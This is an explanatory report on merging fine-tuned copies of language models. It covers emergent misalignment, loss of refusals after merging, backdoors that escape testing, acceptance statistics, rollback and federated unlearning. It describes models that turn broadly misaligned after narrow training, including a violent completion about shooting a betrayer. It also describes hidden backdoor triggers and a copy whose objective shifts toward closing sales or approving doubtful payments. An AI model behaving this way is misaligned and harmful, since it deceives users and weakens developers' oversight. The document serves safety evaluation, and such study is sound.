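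The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

The effect also doesn't appear in many models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and tested twelve open models. They trained one version of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described shooting the person. Only two of the twelve models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became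 more misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others did so in one run.

In those runs, the models learned most of the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Long training can also make copies harder to merge, so using an early checkpoint may help with both problems.

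The training data need not look harmful. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. It compares these rates with the 4.0% that other researchers found after training on misaligned code. Either harmless data can cause misalignment, or the usual test also picks up something milder. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Controlling for response length removed most of the rapid recovery that earlier work had seemed to get from a little good data, so developers can't count on an easy repair.

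Nadaf's experiments suggest why different bad lessons could reinforce each other in a merge. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how the model's activations differed. The differences lay in much the same few directions across four unrelated domains. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Adding them to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Copies that learn bad habits in different jobs may therefore change partly in the same way.

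### What survives a merge

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the merged model unsafe.

Later measurements show that a bad model can also lose its influence quickly. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) used low-rank adapters trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Each kind made a model misaligned on general questions. They merged the two kinds with each other, and merged a misaligned adapter with a benign one. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained. For two misaligned adapters, 100% means the weighted average of their separate rates.

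| Partner's share of the merge | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

Merging with a benign adapter reduced the broad misalignment more than the bad advice itself. When the benign adapter made up 40% of the merge, the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, the narrow behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, survived significantly better than the broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. A developer that tests a merged model only with general questions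 could therefore approve one that still gives bad medical advice.

Merges of copies that are still safe have done well on refusal tests. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six safety-trained models on five harmless tasks covering general instructions, mathematics and programming. For each model, they made all ten pairwise merges of the copies. They then sent the merged models plain harmful requests, and the average rate of harmful answers was 0.0% for all six.

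A merge can even restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. Farn and colleagues averaged each fine-tuned model with its starting model, which amounts to adding the copy's update at a reduced strength λ. For the medical copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this reduced compliance with the 330 harmful instructions from 38.9% to 4.1%, and with another set of 520 from 30.1% to 0.3%. The merged model's medical answers were as similar to the reference answers as the fine-tuned copy's, but this is a weak test of medical knowledge and wouldn't show whether the merge had lost knowledge of a rare drug interaction. Raising λ improved performance on the task but also increased compliance with harmful instructions, and the best balance was at about 0.5 to 0.6.

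### Why the results differ

A simple example can explain most of the disagreement. Suppose a model refuses a particular request when an internal score is above zero, the base model's score is 2, and small changes in the weights change the score proportionally.

If fine-tuning lowers one copy's score by 3, to −1, that copy complies. Averaging it equally with the base model, or with a copy whose score hasn't changed, gives 0.5, so the merged model refuses even though half of the change remains in its weights. This matches the sharp drops that Farn and colleagues, and Zhou and Rodolà, found at roughly equal mixtures. If both copies have scores of −1, their average is also −1, and the merged model complies.

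Whether a merged model refuses a request depends on the merging weights as well as the copies. Suppose training has lowered two copies' scores from 2 to 0.5. Both still refuse, and so does their average. But adding both updates to the base model in full lowers its score by 3, to -1, so the merged model complies. With twenty such copies, a model merged by task arithmetic complies once each update's weight exceeds one fifteenth. A developer that increases the weights to preserve the copies' skills can therefore also amplify a loss of caution that was harmless in each copy.

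Zhe and colleagues merged only copies that were still safe, so their result doesn't contradict Hammoud and colleagues, who included misaligned models. In testing, Zhe and colleagues counted harmful answers to harmful requests, while Zhou and Rodolà looked for bad answers to ordinary questions.

A small loss of caution in all twenty of the developer's copies is therefore a greater risk than a large loss in one. This is inferred from the arithmetic of merging and from merges of two adapters, since none of these experiments merged twenty copies with weakened refusals.

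A copy's assigned share of a merge can also be a poor guide to its influence. Zhou and Rodolà scaled the adapters to equal size in their main experiments. When they kept the adapters' natural sizes, one strongly aligned adapter with a share of only 10% removed both the broad misalignment and the bad advice. An equally large update toward misalignment might dominate a merge just as easily.

Merging a model back towards an earlier version restores refusals only if the earlier version had them. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged instruction-tuned models back towards their pretrained versions, which had not had the same safety training. This improved *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Instruction tuning had increased the average mismatch from 0.02 to 0.53 in one 12-billion-weight model. But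 toxicity rose as the merge moved towards the pretrained model, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. A developer that wants reliable probabilities for pooling beliefs may want to use such a merge, but it would lose some of the safety training.

### Methods that try to protect safety

Hammoud and colleagues address the scaling problem directly by using safety data when choosing the merging weights, so that the merge has to preserve refusals as well as skills. Their method requires good examples of harmful requests and protects mainly against the kinds of request those examples cover. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) introduces *MergeAlign*, which instead merges a safety-aligned model with an expert model in medicine or finance. The paper reports that this makes the expert safer without making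 it less useful in its field.

Other methods change only part of the network so that a copy keeps more of what it has learned. *SafeMERGE*, which Song and Zheng include in their survey, merges selected layers of a fine-tuned model with those of a safety-trained one. *LED-Merging* uses gradients to estimate which neurons matter for each behaviour, then keeps conflicting updates apart. If safety depends on a few identifiable parts, these methods should lose less of what the copy learned than moving the whole copy back towards the base model.

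Protecting the parts of a model that its safety training depends on may not be enough if the rest of the network no longer works with them in the same way. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) identified the attention heads (small units of the network) that one copy needed to judge how harmful a request is. Their merged models still relied on 49% to 65% of those heads but had almost entirely lost the ability. Nadaf tried three ways of editing misalignment out of a model's weights after training, and none of them removed it.

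A developer can also train separate models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and then merge them. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared twelve merging methods with three ways of mixing the data to train a single model. They also proposed RESM, a merging method that splits each layer's update into components and gives more influence to models with unusually large changes. It treats small changes mostly as noise from inconsistent human preferences, and this noise built up as the researchers merged more models. RESM scored 2% to 5% higher than mixing data and 1% to 3% higher than other merging methods.

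The merging weights still determine how much honesty counts relative to helpfulness. Some abilities may also require joint training. Zhou and Rodolà studied adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activations. An adapter trained on two tasks together found a hidden word 23.7% of the time, while no merge of separately trained adapters exceeded 12.6%. If sound judgement depends on learning honesty and harmlessness together, a merged model might lack it too, though there is no sign of this in Yang and colleagues' results.

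### What counting refusals leaves out

Choudhary and colleagues show how a merged model can pass a refusal test even though it has lost an important part of its safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of a small model, Gemma-3-1B-IT, to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale. They trained another copy to refuse disguised harmful requests, then merged the two with equal weights.

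| Model | Correct harm grades | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading copy | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing copy | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Every merge succeeded if measured only by refusals, but none of the merged models could still grade harm, and they refused between 19% and 27% of harmless requests. Their grades were less accurate than random guessing, which would get a quarter right, so they had probably stopped giving valid grades. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) also found that existing merging methods did not resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

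The two updates hardly conflicted in direction, but the refusing copy's update was four to five times as large in every layer, partly because that copy had trained on about 29 times as many examples. TIES gives more weight to large changes, so the merge favoured refusal. Giving both copies the same amount of data didn't solve the problem. The plain average then graded 10.5% of requests correctly, and the best merge for grading graded 20.0% correctly but refused only 29.2% of the disguised requests.

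*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tests fine-tuned models more broadly. It uses 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. It leaves out items from the training domain and measures coherence, capability and refusals separately, so that a confused model doesn't count as a malicious one. Across eight models and thirteen datasets, models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. The same method would work for comparing a base model with a merge.

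Zhou and Rodolà come closest to testing a merged model's goals. Their questions include what the model would wish for and what it would do if it ruled the world, but the answers show only its stated goals. Yang and colleagues test honesty, but it is one of three qualities their merges were meant to improve. Neither experiment shows how a merged model acts on its priorities during a long task.

Refusal tests can miss a change in those priorities, as they did in Tang and Yen's distillation experiments. A merged model that had become more willing to approve doubtful payments could pass the same tests, because approving a payment doesn't involve a harmful request.

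## Deciding what to pool, testing the result and undoing it

At the end of the month, the developer has twenty updates, twenty sets of session records and one base model. A pooling rule would combine everything in the updates, including things that only one organisation should have, so the developer has to decide what belongs in the shared model before choosing a rule.

### Sorting what the copies learned

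| What a copy learned | Example | Where it should go |
|---|---|---|
| A general skill | Reading badly scanned tables | The shared model |
| A fact that is true everywhere | A drug interaction | The shared model, or a shared note if it may change |
| A fact that is true in one workplace | The bank's limit for automatic refunds | That organisation's notes or private adapter |
| Private information | A patient's diagnosis | Nowhere outside the hospital |
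| A change in objective | Closing a sale matters more than accuracy | Nowhere, unless the developer wants it for everyone |

One list of weight changes can contain all five, so sorting is easiest before a copy trains, while the material is still text that people can label and filter. After training, the developer can run the hospital's copy on the other organisations' test tasks. If the copy beats the base model on most of them, it has learned something general. If it improves only on hospital work, a person has to judge whether what it learned is true only at that hospital, or true everywhere but useful only in medicine, like the drug interaction.

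Some lessons are wrong. For example, a copy that worked with a broken tool may have learned to avoid it. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, replays a failure while changing the model, the written instructions and the tools separately. If it can't isolate the cause, it keeps the label "unknown" so that training doesn't teach the model to work around a fault that lies elsewhere. It also judges each failure by the procedure the model had been given at the time. A refund that broke the retailer's rules might be correct at the bank, so a lesson stored without its rule would seem to apply everywhere.

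### When local models beat one global model

*Clustered federated learning* groups participants with similar data and trains one model per group. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CF-LoRA*, group copies by what their low-rank adapters have learned. They had noticed that in an adapter BA, the copies' A matrices stay similar while their B matrices move apart as the data become more varied. Their method has three stages:

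1. For four rounds, the copies average A and each keeps its own B.
2. The server groups the copies whose B matrices point in similar directions.
3. For 46 rounds, the copies freeze A and average B within each group.

With twelve copies of a small language model and mildly different data, clustering reached an average accuracy of 90.5%, compared with 89.0% for one global adapter. With extremely different data, the figures were 93.9% and 78.4%. The larger gain probably overstates the benefit of clustering, because the tasks had only two or three possible answers and each copy's test data had the same mix of answers as its training data. A group's model could therefore score well partly by learning which answer was most common in its members' data.

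Grouping copies badly can be worse than using one global adapter for all of them. When Yi and colleagues assigned copies to groups at random, accuracy fell to 88.0%, a point below the global adapter. An older method that grouped copies by their data averaged 89.2% but did worse than the global adapter on two of five test sets. *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption* (2025) found that groups of one participant also performed poorly, because local data alone were often insufficient.

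The developer may not know which copies belong together. *A Bayesian Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (Wu, Imbiriba and Closas, 2024) considers several possible groupings and weights each by its probability given the data. Twenty copies can be assigned to four groups in 4²⁰ ways, or about 1.1 trillion, so any practical version has to drop most of the groupings. The paper reports better results than methods that choose one grouping early.

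A *personalised* model is one that a participant fine-tunes further on its own data. The evidence favours starting from a single global model. Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models*, trained small reward models for 40 simulated clients in four groups with conflicting tastes, such as humorous or serious answers. Before local tuning, the global model predicted preferences with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, and the clustered models, one per group, did better. After about ten local updates, the global model overtook the clustered ones in all four groups, even though the clusters matched the groups exactly. With 34 real annotators who had compared summaries, the global model was ahead from the start.

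The two results are compatible, because Yi and colleagues gave every copy the global adapter without tuning it locally. Clusters suit organisations that use a model as delivered, while a single model is a better starting point for those that will train it further. But Kim's clients were learning preferences, so local tuning changed each model's objectives. If ten updates are enough to teach a model one client's preferences, the sales firm could restore its copy's bad habit just as quickly after a careful merge. The developer therefore has to test every locally tuned version as well as the shared model.

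An adapter can also have a shared part and a private part. Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SDFLoRA*, give copy *i* the weights

W + B_shared·A_shared + Bᵢ·Aᵢ

and send only the shared matrices to the server. On a seven-billion-weight model with eight clients, adding the private part raised average accuracy from 90.3% to 92.7%, with gains between 0.7 and 3.5 points for individual clients. In their wider comparison with ordinary averaging, the method gained almost nothing on one sentiment task, where the clients presumably had little local to learn.

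To protect privacy, Shen and colleagues limit the size of each example's gradient and add random noise, but only when training the shared part. This preserves more accuracy than adding noise everywhere. However, both parts train on the same local loss, which doesn't ensure that a patient's details end up in the private matrices or that a changed objective stays out of the shared ones.

For the twenty organisations, a sensible order is to try one shared model with private notes first, then add private adapters where notes aren't enough. Separate models for groups of organisations make sense only if the groups are obvious and stable.

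### Acceptance tests for the merged model

The developer should write down its pass marks before it sees any results, and apply them to the merged model itself:

1. On each organisation's held-out tasks, the merged model falls short of the base model by no more than a fixed margin.
2. It answers questions that each organisation has supplied because its copy could answer them and the base model couldn't.
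3. When the question states the facts, such as a 0.12 probability of fraud, it makes the same decision as the base model.
4. It still refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones.

Item 2 shows whether the merged model has kept what one copy learned, which an average score may not reveal. Item 3 tests the model's objective separately from its beliefs. For serious failures, a model usually passes only if none occur, and the number of trials determines how strongly that result suggests such failures are rare.

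If a model fails each trial independently with probability *p*, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this drops to 5% at 2,995 trials. If a model has no failures in 3,000 trials, we can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how fast the required number of trials grows.

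| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures in a million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 |

If one trial fails, the developer would need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same 0.1% limit. It also can't fix that failure, rerun the same prompts and count the second run as clean, because it has now adjusted the model to the test.

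Similar prompts, like correlated reports, provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. By the same formula, if each template has ten variants whose results have a correlation of 0.1, then 3,000 prompts provide as much evidence as about 1,580 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.19%. Kaur treats the formula as a first approximation and recommends modeling the dependence statistically when it is large.

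Long tasks need their own tests, because a failure rate of 0.1% per step gives a 9.5% chance of at least one failure in a hundred independent steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that a clean record can bound the risk of a whole sequence only when combined with a model of how much harm failures do. For example, an agent that notices and reverses a mistaken payment is much safer than one that takes further steps relying on it.

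No number of ordinary trials can rule out a backdoor. If the trigger phrase never appears in the test, the model can pass every trial and still fail whenever a customer types the phrase. Kaur makes the general point that clean results on one distribution of prompts don't limit how often a model can fail on another, unless something links the two distributions.

Searching for failures can provide much stronger evidence than fixed prompts. Suppose a team of testers would find a certain fault 90% of the time if it were present and raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it weren't. One search that finds nothing divides the odds of a fault by nine, since 0.9/0.1 = 9. By Kaur's calculation, it would take about 4,400 clean trials with fixed prompts to get equally strong evidence that a failure rate was 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The testers' rates here are illustrative, and a developer has to measure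 its own by giving the testers a model with a known fault. It could build one by merging in a copy that rewards closing sales by any means. If the testers miss that fault, finding nothing in the real merge is only weak evidence that it is sound.

### Tracing a fault to a copy

Suppose the merged model approves doubtful payments in one test out of fifty, while the base model never does. The developer should first replay the failures with the instructions and tools unchanged and only the weights replaced by the base model's. If the failures disappear, the merge is responsible, and *leave-one-out* testing can help to find the copy. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) defines a copy's score as

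LOO(i) = v(M) − v(M − Uᵢ)

where v is the test result, M is the merged model and Uᵢ is the copy's share of the merged change. For a plain average of twenty, Uᵢ = Δᵢ/20. Subtracting it leaves the other updates at one twentieth of their strength, whereas a real merge of nineteen copies would use one nineteenth. The difference can matter if the model is close to a threshold, so the developer should test the nineteen-copy merge it would actually release.

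With merged weights, leaving out each of the twenty copies in turn takes only twenty subtractions and twenty rounds of testing, which can concentrate on prompts that already produced the failure. If only one copy caused the failure, leaving out half of the remaining candidates at a time would find it in about five tests. Where removing a copy means training again, as in distillation, leave-one-out takes 21 training runs. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) adds that random variation between runs can obscure the effect of a removal, and halving that uncertainty takes four times as many runs.

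Leave-one-out fails when copies duplicate each other's faults. Suppose again that a model refuses a request when an internal score is above zero, and the base model's score is 2. Two copies each lower the merged model's score by 3, to −4. Removing just one of them raises the score to −1, and the model still complies, so neither copy appears responsible. Removing both restores the score to 2, and the model refuses. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of agents, where removing one agent changes nothing because a duplicate does its work.

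The opposite can also happen. If each copy lowers the score by 1.5, the merged score is −1, and removing either copy raises it to 0.5. Leave-one-out then identifies both as harmful, although either would have been harmless without the other. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) studies such interactions between training examples. It calls them *amplification* when a group's effect is much larger than the sum of its members' effects, and *cancellation* when the effects offset each other.

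The *Shapley value* deals with duplicates more fairly. It adds the copies one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each copy makes when it joins. Whichever duplicate joins first causes the fault, so each gets half the blame. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) notes that an exact calculation needs all 2ⁿ combinations, which for twenty copies is 1,048,576 merges. Sampling random orders gives an estimate and takes twenty merges per order. But a share of the blame doesn't tell the developer which copies to remove. If the fault comes from two copies, testing all 190 pairs will identify them. For larger groups, it may be better to return to the base model and add copies back until the fault appears.

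### Small losses over many merges

A developer that merges every month will usually compare each new model with the one it replaces. If each merge lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, nobody will notice the drop on a 3,000-question test where the model scores about 90%, because chance alone produces differences of around 0.8 points between two models. After fifty merges, the model will have lost 10 points, even though every release passed its comparison with the previous one.

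Comparing merges with a fixed reference reveals the loss. The tenth merge scores 2 points below the original base model on the same kind of test, which is more than twice the noise. The developer should therefore keep the original model running and preserve a set of questions that no copy trains on.

Drug regulators call this problem *bio-creep*, in which each new treatment is nearly as good as the last and the standard gradually declines. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software with two measures of accuracy. An update could pass if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated, so every two updates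 left both measures 1.25 points lower. A policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version kept approving them.

Comparing updates only with the original version can also let accuracy swing up and down. In another simulation, the proposals first improved steadily, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. By then the original was so easy to beat that this policy approved almost everything. It did worst of the policies that Feng and colleagues highlight in that simulation, and comparing with the latest version did best. Requiring each update to be acceptable when compared with every approved version controlled the decline in the first simulation and avoided most of the swings in the second.

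For the twenty organisations, which model to compare a merge with depends on what the test measures. Skills should improve, so each merged model has to do at least as well as both the base model and the best earlier release. Objectives should stay as the developer set them, so refusals and priorities should still be compared with the base model's, however many merges there have been.

Repeated testing also raises the chance of approving a bad model. If each test wrongly passes a bad model 5% of the time, fifty bad proposals have a 92% chance of getting at least one through. Feng and colleagues limit the expected number of bad approvals across all the tests. For example, an error rate of about 1.3% per test keeps that number below 0.2 over fifteen updates. They also test each update only on data collected after the developer proposed it, so the developer can't fit the model to the test.

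### Staged release and rollback

Even a good set of tests differs from real work, so the developer should release the merged model in stages. At first, the merged model can process real requests without acting on them while the old model does the work, and people can examine the cases where the two disagree. The merged model can then take over 1% of the traffic. At a million requests a day, that is 10,000 requests, so a fault that occurs in 0.1% of them should appear about ten times on the first day. The trial has to include every kind of workplace, since a fault that occurs only in sales conversations won't appear in a trial at the hospital.

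Early results can also help forecast risks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely the model is to produce a bad answer to each of many queries, then uses the queries with the highest probabilities to estimate how the risk grows with the number of queries. This can detect risks before a bad answer has occurred. The method assumes that future queries resemble past ones, so its forecasts won't cover an attacker who knows a secret trigger.

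To roll back a release, the developer needs to have kept the base model, each update, the merging recipe and the test results for every release. For a model with ten billion weights at two bytes each, twenty updates a month take up 400 gigabytes, which is cheap to store compared with the cost of training. With these files, the developer can restore last month's model immediately and rebuild this month's without the faulty copy's update. Restoring the weights doesn't remove the notes that the faulty model wrote to shared memory, or what student models learned from its answers, so the developer has to check those too.

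Updates stay separable only until the next month's training begins. If all the copies start June from the model merged in May, everything they learn in June builds on the hospital's May contribution. Subtracting that contribution in July removes the original change but not its effects on the other nineteen copies. The developer could avoid this by having every organisation keep training its own copy and merging all the accumulated updates into the original base model each time. But the copies would then move further apart every month, and distant copies merge badly. As a compromise, the developer could start all the copies from a new shared model every few months and accept that a later rollback may have to return to that model.

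### Removing one participant's influence

Suppose the hospital leaves the scheme a year later and wants its contribution removed. *Federated unlearning* tries to do this without repeating the whole training process. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines success as a model that behaves like one retrained from the start without that participant. The paper describes four families of methods: reconstructing the model from stored updates, altering or pruning the weights that hold the unwanted learning, estimating the effect of that learning from the curvature of the loss, and running training in reverse.

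The retrained model may still retain much of what it learned from the hospital's data. In an image experiment by Wei and colleagues, the retrained model misclassified only a small part of the removed participant's data, because it had learned the same patterns from the other participants' data. They argue that unlearning should leave this shared knowledge alone, because erasing it would harm the remaining participants, especially those with similar data, and later training would restore it anyway. Likewise, removing the sales firm won't remove a habit that other organisations also rewarded.

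*Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) reduces the communication and computation needed for retraining by selecting which participants take part. During the original run, the server records how well each participant's updates agreed with the overall change, giving extra weight to rounds in which the model was learning fastest. When someone leaves, the server retrains only with participants that helped the shared model and whose updates were least like the departing one's. In tests on small image models, where one participant had deliberately mislabelled its data, this took about 69% less communication and 57% to 61% less computation than full retraining. On one dataset, the model scored 0% on the mislabelled data after unlearning, which is correct when the labels are wrong. If the departing participant were a hospital with correct data, such a low score would mean the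 method had also destroyed what the model learned from others.

There is less evidence for language models. *FIRM* (2026) removes knowledge in a single round by combining updates that erase it with information about what to retain, but it reports no tests on models with more than eight billion weights and leaves poisoned updates to future work. Wei and colleagues also cite studies that found current tests too weak to verify that unlearning has worked. These experiments measure lost knowledge or accuracy, so they don't show that unlearning would remove a changed objective. A developer that needs to remove one should return to a checkpoint from before the change, train again, and then repeat the tests of the model's priorities.

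### Periodic inspections and tests before release

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel prefers monthly or quarterly government inspections for constantly updated models. Patel also warns that a fixed regime adopted now could entrench methods that no longer suit the technology.

Inspections alone would leave long gaps. A company that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, makes 144 releases in a thirty-day month, and a monthly inspection examines one of them. A fault that enters the day after an inspection and affects 0.1% of a million daily requests would cause about 29,000 failures before the next inspection. Developers can run automatic tests with a few thousand prompts before every release, but skilled testers can't repeat a full search every five hours. Slow changes that build up over many merges are also easier to see by comparing versions released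 far apart. Patel objects to government checks tied to one moment. That objection doesn't rule out developers testing every release themselves, or inspectors examining the accumulated change and the tests.

Medical software regulation has a more developed version of this arrangement. According to Feng and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms until 2019 and reviewed later changes separately. That year it proposed letting companies specify in advance which changes they expected to make and how they would check them. Once the FDA had approved a plan, the company could release updates that followed it without seeking approval again. The proposal didn't say what the checks should be, and Feng and colleagues wrote their paper to fill that gap. For the developer with twenty copies, such a plan would specify the fixed reference, the margins,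 the error budget and the conditions for rollback.

AI companies still mostly organise their own practice around new models. According to Kaur, every major laboratory publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model. In a preliminary review of nine such disclosures, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none that included information on how closely related the trials were. An inspector who visits quarterly would need both numbers for every release since the last visit.
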